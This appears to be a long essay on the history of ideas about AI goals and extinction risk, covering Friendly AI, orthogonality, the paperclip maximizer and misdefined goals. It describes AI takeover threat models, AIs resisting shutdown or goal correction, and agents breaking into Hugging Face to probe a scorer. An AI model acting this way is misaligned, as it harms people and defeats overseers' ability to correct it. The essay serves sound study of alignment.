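Each premise can fail while the other two hold. If there are no moral truths, a superintelligence can't discover any. If there are some, it may never look for them, since a machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann Hypothesis gains nothing by studying ethics. And a machine that did find them might not be motivated by them. It could understand moral philosophy thoroughly and use that knowledge mainly to predict what people would object to.

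People would not be safe even if all three premises were true, because the moral truth might not favor us.

### Yudkowsky's reasons for hurrying

At seventeen, Yudkowsky held a version of the hopeful view that a superintelligence would be good without being designed to be. In a September 1998 message, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading a sentence on page 47 about the point where extrapolation breaks down. He agreed with it and immediately decided that he had found his life's work. He wrote *Staring into the Singularity* within months.

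In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians about the essay on November 18. The essay included what he called the Interim Meaning of Life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" It was interim because he expected a superintelligence to find the permanent one. In December he quoted the essay's definition of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend, but not what it wants. A mind that was smarter in this sense might well understand ethics better, but it would not necessarily care about being ethical.

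Yudkowsky's advice on building AIs that month was to "give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose". A critic objected that nobody had adequately explained the difference between ethics and emotion, and asked him not to reply with phrases like "the Meaning of Life", as if there were only one. Yudkowsky answered that he had already posted many kilobytes on how evolved priorities differ from a "self-justifying goal system", and that repeating himself wouldn't help.

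He gave a fuller argument two years later, when Alejandro Dubrovsky asked on the list what chain of logic led him to seek the Singularity. Yudkowsky (1998) began with a mind that has no goals. Either every possible goal has zero value, or at least one has some. He labeled the probability that something has value "Unknown". If we call it p, and write V(A) for what an action A is worth if something does have value, then the expected value of A is

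p × V(A) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(A)

Changing p multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so it does not change which option is best. As long as p is above zero, a person can choose as if something certainly matters. Yudkowsky added that nobody knew what mattered, but that a superintelligence could probably find out and would then do what was right. He concluded that building a superintelligence was a good subgoal, whatever the supergoal was.

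The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would act on the moral truth once it found it, and building one has a high V(A) only if it would. He supported that assumption by saying he didn't see "anything else for a superintelligence to do". The zero is also questionable, because it counts the death of everyone as no loss if no goal has objective value, though most people would still mind.

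In the same message Yudkowsky assumed that moral questions have one set of answers, independent of anyone's opinion, and expected the answers to be "as strange and alien as quantum physics or general relativity". Human survival might have no value under a morality that strange, and he seems to have been ready to accept this. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors". In *The Plan to Singularity*, he defined failure as any event that sterilized the Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. Read literally, this definition would not count a superintelligence replacing humanity as a failure, because the superintelligence would still exist.

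### "Why would AI want to be friendly?"

In September 2000, less than six weeks after Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Institute, an Extropian who posted as Zero Powers asked why an AI would want to be friendly to people. He was not afraid that an AI would be malignant, but could not see why it would "give a hoot about our puny, little problems". He wrote that in its place he would feel that people were taking advantage of him, and would rather go exploring.

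Brent Allsop gave the most optimistic answer. He asked the list to imagine that a pack of dogs had created us. We would want to know what their sense of smell was like, and in return we would help them see color. He also expected greater minds to give lesser ones more attention in total, even as a smaller share of their attention, since 0.1 percent of a billion is far more than 1 percent of ten. But this argument assumes that the machine enjoys new sensations and likes to share them. If it gave lesser minds no share of its attention, they would get none however much it grew.

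Michael Lorrey expected an AI to recognize that it owed its existence to people. He thought it would learn how markets work and trade its help for more processing power and independence. Oversight systems would put down any psychopathic machine. Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey had not explained how a wish for independence would get into a seed AI. He also thought oversight was impossible unless the overseer was more intelligent than the AI, and wrote that nobody could "put down" a superintelligence like a wounded pet.

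Jon Reeves asked why an AI would be *un*friendly. He thought that exterminating or enslaving billions of people would take time and energy, and that most intelligent beings valued diversity. Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would have no motive to exterminate anyone, but worried that it would not distinguish people from other matter. He also asked how a wish for diversity would get into "an arbitrary piece of source code".

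Later in the month Molloy suggested keeping AIs happy and letting them know whom to thank. Leitl answered that this would work only while AIs were on an equal footing with people, because nobody can reciprocate to a god. Samantha Atkins considered two reasons a god might still notice people, that they are conscious and that they made it, but dismissed both with "Go tell it to the chimps." She still hoped that compassion between species "makes really good logical sense" and that extreme intelligence leads to it, though she admitted that nobody had worked out why it would. When Leitl wrote that an AI could get nothing from people except their atoms, Atkins replied that, if so, everybody should work to make sure nobody ever built one.

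Yudkowsky complained on September 24 that nobody was bothering to distinguish subgoals from supergoals. The complaint was fair. Gratitude, fair trade and a love of variety might each make a machine kind, but only if the machine valued them for their own sake or had some other goal that they served. Almost nobody in the thread explained where such a goal would come from.

Yudkowsky's own position depended on whether there was an objective morality. If there was none, which he thought "seems to be the default scenario", all supergoals were arbitrary, and a superintelligence should do what people asked "for lack of anything better to do". If there was one, the superintelligence would find it, and the programmers' initial suggestions would "get junked anyway". He added that it should keep those suggestions until it had something better, and that noticing they had no ultimate justification was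 not enough reason to drop them.

Zero Powers objected, asking whether Yudkowsky was "pretty much conceding" that there would be little assurance of a human-friendly AI. The member who signed as "xgl" had drawn a similar conclusion from Yudkowsky's earlier writings. He wrote that such a mind, if it acted at all, would do only what was objectively right, so he would approach it "with fear and trembling" even if it was humanity's best option.

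The other half of Yudkowsky's answer was also weak, because a machine with arbitrary goals already has something to do and has no reason to take requests. He gave a better reason to expect friendliness on September 7, when he said it would be among the AI's goals because "the programming team put it there". By September 29, he had a working standard for what the team should put there. A Friendly AI would not destroy or modify any sentient being without that being's permission, and would try to carry out legitimate requests after checking for unintended consequences.

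### Painting the cars green

By May 2001 the Institute had an argument against automatic benevolence that did not depend on what morality is. When a mind considers changing its goals, it can judge the change only by the goals it already has. This is why the car-factory AI in *What is Friendly AI?* resists a switch from green paint to red.

Suppose the AI expects to paint another thousand cars. Its present goal assigns a thousand points to a thousand green cars and zero to a thousand red ones, so it refuses to switch to red. It would refuse even if it believed the engineers when they explained that customers now prefer red, because its goal assigns no points to satisfying customers.

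By the same reasoning, the AI can know what is right and have no motive to do it. Suppose it proves that it ought to stop painting and look after people. If it adopted this conclusion as a goal, it would paint no more green cars, so it has the same reason to refuse.

The AI would resist even engineers who only wanted to make its goal less absolute, because that might lead to red cars later. The engineers would have to build in a willingness to be corrected while the AI was still too weak to stop them. The Institute compared this with the Y2K bug, the fault in programs that stored years as two digits. Using four digits took almost no effort if a programmer planned for it at the start, but changing to four digits afterward took a great deal.

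The remedy was to have the AI treat its goals like uncertain facts. Suppose a programmer types that the sky is blue. A simple program stores the statement, and someone has to correct it by hand if it is wrong. A more capable AI would record that a programmer had typed it, estimate how much programmers know about the sky, and assign the claim a probability. If the programmer wrote the next day that the sky is purple at night, the AI would realize that it had believed in a blue sky only on the programmer's word, so the new statement should override the old one.

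In the factory, "green" would become a guess about what color the cars should be. The AI might give this guess a 95 percent chance of being right. If the people who supplied it then said that they now wanted red, the probability of green would drop to almost nothing, and painting the cars red would score higher by the AI's own standard. The Institute used the term "external reference semantics" for letting an AI treat its goals as possibly wrong. It used "causal validity semantics" for having the AI trace a goal back to the people who supplied it, so that their mistakes count against the goal.

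The Institute also thought that green paint should have been a subgoal of making cars, not a supergoal, and that making cars should have been a subgoal of giving people what they want.

The Institute estimated that all this would take little work compared with building the AI, though it added that researchers could not yet be certain that Friendly AI was possible. The estimate looks optimistic, because an AI that accepts corrections has to know whose statements count as corrections and what to do when those people disagree or are mistaken.

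The hopeful view could also be partly right about an AI with uncertain goals. An AI built to do whatever is right, treating everything its programmers told it as a first guess, would change its behavior if it made a moral discovery. But it would do so because someone had designed it to look for such discoveries and act on them.

### The change of late 2002

Yudkowsky publicly changed his theory between 1998 and 2001. He first held that a superintelligence would do right because it had nothing else to do, and by 2001 that its makers had to give it good goals. He later described a second change, in how dangerous he thought the work was, but his own account is the only source for it. In June 2002, he was still telling SL4 that the 2001 model of Friendliness was current.

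In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) placed the turning point in late 2002, when he realized what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have done, so far as the proposals were coherent enough to do anything. He had not been about to run any code, but refused to take comfort in that because he had intended to write it. He recalled that even after he accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, he had not emotionally believed that he could fail, just as a teenager without a seat belt doesn't believe in car crashes. He decided that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready."

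This fits the confident tone of the 2001 article. The dates are less certain. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another essay about the same period, Yudkowsky admitted that he was not sure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* cited a message from December 9, 2002, in which Yudkowsky offered ideas for enhancing human intelligence to anyone who could spend at least $100 million a year, but the reader could not tell whether he wrote it before or after the realization.

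Yudkowsky's later essays also simplify his earlier views. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalled believing in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do right. The 1998 message is more hesitant, and by September 2000 he thought there was probably no objective morality to find. But the essay explains well what was wrong with his argument, which assumed that if something is right, there must be an argument for it that would compel every possible mind.

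*Could Anything Be Right?* describes another gap in his reasoning. He had not known how to tell whether it was right to kill people, but expected a superintelligence to work it out. He had not asked where it would get a procedure for this if he could not write one into the first AI, which would write the next, and so on. His inability to write the procedure does not by itself prove that an AI could not find the answer, since chess programs find moves that their programmers would never see. But chess programmers specify what counts as winning, and the superintelligence he imagined had no equivalent standard for what is right.

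### Values from values

Hibbard made a similar point from outside the Institute. On May 9, Hibbard (2003) posted *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* to SL4 and another list. One respondent defended the guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values, and Hibbard answered that values can be derived only from other values. The philosopher David Hume had argued much the same in the eighteenth century, when he doubted that anyone could derive what ought to be from statements about what is. If Hibbard was right, a machine that works out its own values must start with some, and the values it ends up with depend on them.

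Hibbard complained that the Institute had left those starting values to the programmers. Its guidelines had no rigorous standards for words like "good" and "mistaken", and only an AI that was already superintelligent could apply the definition of friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI*. He expected whoever paid for the machine to choose its values. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose military and political power. He had his own design with different starting values.

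None of this refutes moral realism. There may be moral truths that a green-paint AI could prove and would ignore. A realist could also argue that an AI which sees a conclusive reason to stop and carries on is irrational, like someone who accepts every step of a proof but rejects the conclusion. The realist may be right, but this kind of irrationality would not stop the AI from painting cars green.

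The assumption that a mind has clear and fixed goals is easier to attack. People often find out what they want by thinking about it, and an argument or a friendship can change what they want. An early AI's goals might be just as unclear and changeable, and it might then defend them less stubbornly than the painter does. Its values could drift, but the argument gives no reason to expect them to drift toward kindness.

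In 2012 Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (Yudkowsky's term was "supergoal"). *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* defends the thesis and compares it with Hume's separation of reason and morality, but gives it a narrower scope. It uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency, the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. Read this way, the thesis is hard to deny, but it covers only which minds are possible and does not predict which ones people will build.

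The thesis is also easy to confuse with related claims. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan published on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky explained it partly by saying that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, found the rest too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that it all meant roughly the same thing. But the two claims differ, because moral internalism could be true and an AI could still fail to be nice, either because there were no moral truths or because it never looked for them.

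The older hope that a superintelligence would be good without being designed to be has also persisted. *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem*, a 2025 forum post, argues that an AI that keeps improving itself must arrive at "Superwisdom" rather than goals that involve human extinction.

A better objection is that a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible but may be unlikely. Nobody can write a truly complex final goal into a machine in advance, so a superintelligence would have to learn its final goals. Learning them would require reasoning about what to pursue for its own sake, which is a large part of ethics. This objection has some force against the green-paint example, where the goal is four words long and the AI never has to interpret it. It also applies to the Institute's own remedy, in which the AI learns goals.

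In an essay for Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky answered hopes of this kind with the example of an AI that learns its values from pictures of happy, smiling people. While the AI is weak, it makes people smile, and its programmers think the method works. Once it is powerful enough, it covers the universe with molecular smiley faces. More intelligence only makes it better at pursuing the wrong final goal it has learned. A defender could answer that matching pictures to labels is a poor imitation of moral reasoning, but somebody would then have to design a machine that does reason morally, so its goodness would not be automatic.

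## Indifference: harm from an AI whose goals leave people out

An AI is indifferent to people if its goals give them no weight. Such an AI has neither malice nor kindness toward them, and it rates a plan that kills everyone the same as a plan that kills nobody if both achieve its goals equally well.

### The same deaths for different reasons

Suppose two AIs each take the Earth apart. One does it to kill people. The other does it to get material for computers, and nothing in its goals counts against killing the people who live there. Everybody dies in both cases. But if an uninhabited planet were easier to mine, only the hostile AI would still have a reason to start with the Earth.

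Two imaginary traffic controllers show the same difference on a smaller scale. One runs over pedestrians because it has no notion that this is bad, and the other does it out of spite. If the city builds footbridges, the first stops killing people because they are no longer in the way of its cars, but the spiteful one will look for other victims.

Builders can cure a hostile AI's hostility by removing its hatred, but an indifferent AI has no hatred to remove, so they have to give it a goal that counts people's deaths as a loss. Removing a hostile AI's hatred without adding such a goal would make it indifferent, and people might be no safer.

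The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to calling an AI a "psychopath" for destroying the Earth to get iron. He argued that a psychopath departs from human norms, and that those norms never applied to the AI, any more than they apply to a nuclear weapon.

People find it hard to keep in mind that an AI could harm them out of indifference. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft book chapter on AI as a global risk, cited an experiment in which Barrett and Keil told people stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimeter of the Earth. People still treated Uncomp much as they would a person, though less so than another group treated God. The experiment tested ideas about where such a being is and what it can attend to, not its motives, but it helps explain why readers who hear of a machine killing people look for a grudge.

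### Mistakes and subgoal stomps

In 2001, Yudkowsky was not greatly alarmed by the Riemann machine, which turns the solar system into computer hardware to settle a mathematical question. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he classed it as a "subgoal stomp", an error in which a subgoal undermines the supergoal it was supposed to serve.

Suppose somebody asks a Friendly AI to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. The AI's supergoal is to help people, and the proof is only a subgoal of that. If it converts the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, it kills the person who wanted the proof. Yudkowsky called this mistake a larger version of putting on your shoes before your socks.

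He thought it could happen in two ways, one of which was that the AI might not look far enough ahead to notice what the conversion would do to people. To prevent this, he suggested rules of thumb for when the AI should think longer, such as checking how many grams of matter an action would affect. That rule would make an AI pause before dropping a hundred-kilo refrigerator from a third-story window, and certainly before using up a planet. He also expected any AI clever enough to convert the solar system to be clever enough to notice that doing so was not Friendly.

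Alternatively, a programmer might make the proof the AI's supergoal. The programmer wants the proof for a reason and would not kill six billion people to get it, but the AI receives the order without the reason. It then has no higher goal that counts against the conversion. Yudkowsky thought only "sheer gibbering stupidity" and total recklessness would lead anyone to build such a machine. But he noticed that people worried about controlling AIs often proposed milder versions of this design, because they thought a fixed order would be safer than one that depended on context.

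Only an AI with the proof as its supergoal is indifferent. An AI that wants to help people but fails to look ahead makes what Yudkowsky called a "non-malicious mistake", a failure to achieve its own supergoals. He considered such mistakes among the least frightening ways for a Friendly AI to go wrong. The AI would regret the result, find the cause and fix it, so each mistake would make the next less likely. An AI that doubted its own competence could also put off anything dangerous for hours or years, until it had better software or hardware. People often can't wait because they have to keep up with rivals who take risks.

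Yudkowsky also expected builders to get plenty of warning. He guessed that they would see a hundred innocent mistakes before one that made the AI act in an unFriendly way, and several dozen obvious catastrophic failures before one that nobody noticed. He had no data behind these numbers, and he described a worse sequence that could also happen, in which a young AI makes an innocent error that flattens its whole system of goals and nobody notices. By the time the damage would show, the AI is clever enough to hide it and has no reason to regret the mistake.

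The traffic controller without spite could cause harm through ignorance or because of its goal. If its supergoal is to save lives and it has not learned what cars do to pedestrians, learning this should correct its behavior. But if its supergoal is only to shorten journeys, the same knowledge gives it no new reason to brake. A more intelligent version would fully understand injuries and would use that knowledge to reduce delays by routing traffic around the ambulances.

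### The paperclip maximizer

Paperclips later replaced the Riemann Hypothesis as the standard example. A paperclip maximizer is an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody feels strongly about paperclips, whereas people do feel strongly about curing cancer or winning wars.

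Yudkowsky defined the goal more exactly in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum. The AI takes whichever action it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and each paperclip earns one point for every second it lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A thousand paperclips that last an hour earn 3.6 million points, the same as one paperclip that lasts almost six weeks. The AI therefore has a reason to protect its paperclips as well as make them, and there is no maximum score it can reach.

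The earliest dated message to mention a paperclip-making AI is one Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list on March 11, 2003. He referred in passing to an intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, without presenting the idea as new. He counted it among "hostile" AIs even though it would bear nobody ill will, which shows how loosely the participants could use the word.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, brought the paperclip example to an academic audience. He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, that ran from July 28 to August 2, and it was on his website by August 5. Yudkowsky had used the example publicly more than four months earlier, but Bostrom probably wrote the paper well before the conference, so the dates can't show who had the idea first. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on other points but credits nobody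 for the example.

Yudkowsky says he believes the idea was his, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message he remembered writing. No one is known to have found it. LessWrong wiki editors first credited the idea to Bostrom, then to conversations between the two men in about 2003, and finally to Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians.

### What the paperclips were meant to show

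Many readers thought the story was about an AI that someone orders to make paperclips. If that were the whole danger, people could avoid it by giving better orders.

Yudkowsky has since given a different account of what he meant, in which the designers try to give the AI some other goal, but its internal processes produce one that looks random to us. Tiny molecular shapes that resemble paperclips happen to satisfy that goal best per gram of matter. AI researchers now call this a failure of inner alignment, because the AI ends up with a different goal from the one its designers tried to give it. In a failure of outer alignment, the AI has the intended goal, but that goal is bad. The LessWrong editors renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" to discourage the popular reading. They first presented the inner-alignment lesson as the original one, but later changed their note to say that Yudkowsky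 "has since stated" it.

The change was sensible. Yudkowsky's explanation dates from 2018, fifteen years after the message, which is too brief to confirm or refute it. If he did mean this in 2003, his view had changed a lot since *Creating Friendly AI*, in which only a reckless fool would build a machine that cared about nothing but one mathematical proof. Even a careful team could end up with a squiggle maximizer while trying to build something else.

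Bostrom first used paperclips as an example of a completely arbitrary goal that a superintelligence might have, and that it would defend "with all its might" against anyone who tried to change it. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team makes a big mistake in designing an AI's goals, and the AI turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not say what the mistake was, so his example could involve either a bad instruction or a goal that nobody chose.

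Even so, he wrote that building superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible seemed to be the way to keep the overall risk lowest. He expected somebody to build it sooner or later, and thought it could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

### Why most goals would lead to the same place

The argument from indifference to disaster has four premises:

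1. The AI's goals give people no weight.
2. More matter, more energy and more safety from interference would help with nearly any goal.
3. People are made of matter, live on matter that the AI could use, and might interfere with it.
4. The AI is strong enough to take what it wants.

If all four are true, the AI will kill people or push them aside even though harming them was never its goal. In a sentence that people still quote, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He finished the draft of the chapter in August 2006, and it appeared in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He thanked Goertzel, Hanson and Hibbard, among others, for comments and criticism, though all three disagreed with him about AI.

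According to the passage around that sentence, the AI would not need a robot army, blackmail or economic pressure. With molecular nanotechnology, which would let it build things atom by atom, it could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. People would survive only if the AI took into account what the rearrangement did to them. Yudkowsky put the same point in economic terms in his 2016 exchange with Caplan on Econlib, where he wrote that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost for a paperclip maximizer, which is the paperclips it could have made from you.

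The sentence about atoms is memorable but slightly misleading, since human bodies are a tiny part of the available matter. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 billion kilograms, and the Earth weighs about 15 trillion times as much. An AI could easily do without our atoms, but it would find it harder to do without the land we live on and the sunlight that grows our food. If it covered the land with solar panels, or ran so many machines that their heat boiled the oceans, everyone would die even if the AI had no use for their bodies.

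Yudkowsky had described the general pattern in 2001, when he wrote that some subgoals are "convergent", meaning that they serve many different supergoals and so will appear in an AI even if nobody designs them. His main example was becoming more effective. An AI that wants almost anything will want the future to contain a capable agent with the same goals, and the simplest way to arrange this is to survive and improve itself. But any other agent with the same goals would do equally well, even one that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran, so this wish to survive is quite unlike the human instinct.

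He listed self-improvement and curiosity as convergent subgoals that could be useful in a Friendly AI, and turning human bodies into computronium as one to avoid. He wrote that the gain from converting the whole solar system might be "extremely minor", but an AI would still choose it if its goals gave no weight to what was already there. He also insisted that convergent subgoals have no "magical power" over an AI that cares about people. Such an AI would reject any that conflicted with its supergoal.

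Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the argument its best-known general form in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that, unless its designers take special care, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The rules of chess don't call for any of this, but the robot can win more games if it has more computing power and stays turned on.

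Omohundro expected even very different AIs to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals from changing, and gather resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives" because they would be present unless something explicitly counteracted them, which designers might succeed in doing.

By this argument, an AI could act much like Skynet without hating anyone. Suppose the chess robot expects to win a thousand games if it keeps running and none if its operators switch it off. Stopping the operators is then worth a thousand games to it. If it controls nuclear missiles and sees no gentler way to stop them, it might do what Skynet does in *Terminator 2*. Unlike a hostile machine, the robot would leave the survivors alone once they could not threaten it and had nothing it could use. But if its goal has no upper limit, that might never happen, because it would always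 have a use for the land they lived on.

### How much weight is enough

An invented example shows why it matters how much an AI cares about people, not only whether it does. Suppose the world contains 100 units of resources, people need one of them to live, and the AI can take all 100 without resistance. It gets one point for each unit it uses, plus *w* points if people survive. Taking everything scores 100 and leaving people their unit scores 99 + *w*, so an AI that maximizes its score will be sure to spare people only if *w* is greater than 1.

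| Weight on people's survival (*w*) | Score for taking everything | Score for leaving one unit | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | Takes everything |
| 0.5 | 100 | 99.5 | Takes everything |
| 2 | 100 | 101 | Leaves people their unit |

The AI in the middle row is not indifferent to people, since it would save them if doing so took less than half a unit. They die anyway because it has a better use for their unit. People survive only if their weight is greater than the value of whatever else the AI could do with the things they need.

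The required weight falls sharply if each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI the more it has. Suppose its points from resources equal the square root of the number of units it uses. Then 100 units are worth 10 points and 99 units are worth about 9.95, so any weight above about 0.05 is enough to save everyone. A paperclip maximizer is a bad case because it values its millionth paperclip as much as its first.

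Bostrom also pointed out that if a superintelligence could provide enormous benefits, even a tiny share of them would guarantee everybody "a very long and very good life". An AI that cared a little, and whose need for resources had limits, might have to give up little to provide this. But somebody would still have to make sure that the AI cared a little about the right thing.

### Trade with a weak AI

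In the example, the AI could take everything without a fight. Now suppose it controls only 5 of the 100 units and people control the rest. If it sells its services, it expects to end up with 10. If it attacks, it has a 2 percent chance of getting all 100 units, and otherwise people switch it off and it gets nothing. Attacking has an expected value of 0.02 × 100 = 2 units, so the AI trades, even though it gives people no weight.

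The AI would keep trading until its chance of winning an attack passed 10 percent. At 11 percent, attacking would be worth 11 units and trading still only 10, so it would attack, though its goals had not changed. People who had traded with it for years would have learned that trading was profitable, but not whether the AI liked them.

In the LessWrong Wiki's account, a paperclip maximizer that starts with roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, or earn money and buy them. It takes over the Earth only after becoming far more intelligent or, in another version, after society has automated so much that a fairly narrow trick is enough.

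In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had written that a cautious economic forecaster would assume an AI has to cooperate with people to survive, whatever its supergoals, while someone designing a safe AI should assume it has its own nanotechnology and doesn't need anybody. He compared this to building a bridge, where a cautious accountant expects half the usual traffic and a cautious engineer expects ten times as much. This is fair advice to designers, but planning for heavy traffic is not the same as predicting it, and the argument for disaster requires that the AI actually become that powerful.

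### Would a strong AI still have reasons to cooperate?

Some people expect trade to protect us even from a much stronger AI. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by paying him to type, because her time is worth more in the operating room. A superintelligence might likewise gain by leaving some jobs to people.

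But the surgeon can't remake the secretary into a better worker, whereas a superintelligence could use the resources that keep people alive to build its own workers. Suppose people live on their one unit and sell the AI goods worth 0.2 units. If the AI takes their unit, it loses the 0.2 from trade but gains 1. The economists' argument shows that trade is better than no trade when each side keeps what it owns, but not that trade is better than theft for a party that can steal safely.

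A better hope is that there would be many AIs of similar strength. They would need rules against stealing from one another, and the same rules might protect people, since an AI that let others rob people might be robbed next. This fits Hanson's expectation that no single AI would outpace the rest of the world. *Creating Friendly AI* describes one version of this future in which the AIs could seriously harm people only if most of them agreed to it, and another in which a single unFriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. The AIs could also agree to respect each other's property without respecting ours.

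### Goals that an AI could finish

The paperclip example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the goal of making as many paperclips as possible is never finished. An AI with a limited goal, such as making ten paperclips, would seem to have no use for the solar system.

Yudkowsky partly accepted this in 2001. He called a goal "once-off" if nothing could undo it after the AI had achieved it. After achieving such a goal, an AI would have no further reason to exist. He guessed that it would become inactive, go on pursuing some leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". Proving the Riemann Hypothesis seems to be such a goal, since nobody can unprove a theorem. But an AI might use up the solar system while working on the proof, and its lack of goals afterward would not protect anyone.

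An AI with the goal of making just ten paperclips could still harm people by trying to become more certain that it has succeeded. Suppose it gets one point if exactly ten exist and zero otherwise. It makes ten, counts them, and is 99.9 percent sure that it has counted correctly. If it used the resources that people live on to build better sensors, it could be 99.99 percent sure. This would raise its expected score by only 0.0009 points, but nothing in its goals weighs against taking the resources.

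This reply has a weakness, because a designer could build a penalty for using resources into the goal. If the AI loses 0.01 points for each unit of resources it uses, better sensors would lose it more points than they gain, and it stops. So an AI with limited goals could be safe while giving people no weight, as a thermostat is. The designer has to set the penalty in advance, though, and it has to stay in place as the AI rewrites itself. Indifference therefore need not be fatal, but this doesn't show that builders who have not thought about the problem would get a limited AI by luck.

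### Whether real machines maximize anything

The argument is about an AI that compares every plan by a single score. People, by contrast, have many conflicting goals, get tired or bored, and often accept the first option that seems good enough. No computer could compare every possible plan either.

Yudkowsky answered the point about limited computing power by weakening the definition. The AI need not consider every action, as long as it prefers the one with more expected paperclips whenever it has worked out the consequences of two. Omohundro went further and expected a self-improving AI to become more consistent over time, because inconsistency is wasteful. If a machine will pay a cent to exchange A for B, another to exchange B for C, and a third to exchange C for A, it ends up with A again and is three cents poorer. A machine able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove the inconsistency.

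Omohundro's argument for consistency is good, but a consistent AI need not be indifferent to people. It could value paperclips, music and human survival, each with diminishing returns, without losing money to a scheme that exploits inconsistent preferences. The argument concerns how an AI would pursue its goals and doesn't establish whether those goals would include people.

Later editors of the LessWrong entry weakened its claims. According to an earlier version, any future general AI would destroy us unless it had human values. According to the revised version, an AI with "full power" would destroy most of what people could hope for from the future unless its values were sufficiently close to ours. This is easier to defend, but much now depends on whether any AI would get full power.

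A maximizer might also stop being one. In an essay on the paperclip story, Venkat Arun imagined some machines in a vast paperclip industry going rogue and evolving, much as some viruses may have begun as genetic material that escaped from cells. He thought this could lead to exploration, conflict and perhaps even culture, so "a barren objective does not necessarily produce a barren world". He agreed that the outcome would still be a catastrophe for people, who would have died before any of this began.

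AI systems now cause harm while pursuing other goals. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to have been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The break-in therefore looks more like a step toward another goal than an act of hostility. But it is very weak evidence about extinction, because the motive is an inference from what the agents did and wrote, and it does not show how much weight they gave to people. Breaking into a company's computers also requires far less capability than taking over the world, and agents trying to understand a scorer might stop once they understand it.

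## Goals meant to be kind but wrongly defined

A builder can try to make a machine care about people and still define its goal wrongly, as the engineer did in Williamson's story. Such a goal matches what is good for people in the situations the builder had in mind but not in others.

Programmers can correct an AI's indifference to people by giving people's lives some weight in its goal. A misdefined goal already gives weight to the wrong thing, so adding more makes matters worse. Suppose programmers tell a machine to value smiles, and it starts drugging people to get them. Doubling the value of a smile would give the machine twice as much reason to use the drug.

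The two failures can still end the same way. A machine that drugs people to make them smile still needs people. If it finds something easier to produce that fits its definition of a smile, it no longer needs them, and neither does the paperclip maximizer. Between 2003 and 2006, Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about whether a well-meant design would lead to this outcome.

### Hibbard's loving machine

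In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to injure people. He argued that laws are always ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

Hibbard proposed shaping the goals of machines. A machine that learns needs a signal to strengthen behavior that turns out well and weaken behavior that turns out badly, a process called reinforcement learning. Hibbard thought that emotions provide this signal in people, and that a machine's basic emotion should be "unconditional love for all humans".

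Programmers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic value, so that human happiness reinforced whatever those machines had done to cause it. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and perhaps health and wealth, and would value those predictions too.

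Hibbard pointed out that a machine maximizing average happiness would gain from the deaths of unhappy people. For example, three people with happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1 have an average of 6, but if the third dies, the average rises to 8.5. His model for the machine's values was a mother, who values each child and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also warned against giving machines any interests of their own, or even a wish for human company, in case people wanted to be alone. He does not discuss in the column what would happen if the machine used to recognize happiness misidentified it.

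### The mannequins

Yudkowsky raised that problem on SL4 in May 2003, during the argument that followed Hibbard's critique of the Institute's guidelines. He had challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable rule that would make AI safer. In the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) suggested requiring powerful learning machines to start with human happiness as their only value. An algorithm trained by experts in human behavior would recognize happiness from faces, voices and body language.

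Yudkowsky replied the same day that both "euphoride", an imaginary happiness drug, and "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this rule. He added that the design would seem to work while the AI was too weak to replace people, or calculated that it would lose if it tried.

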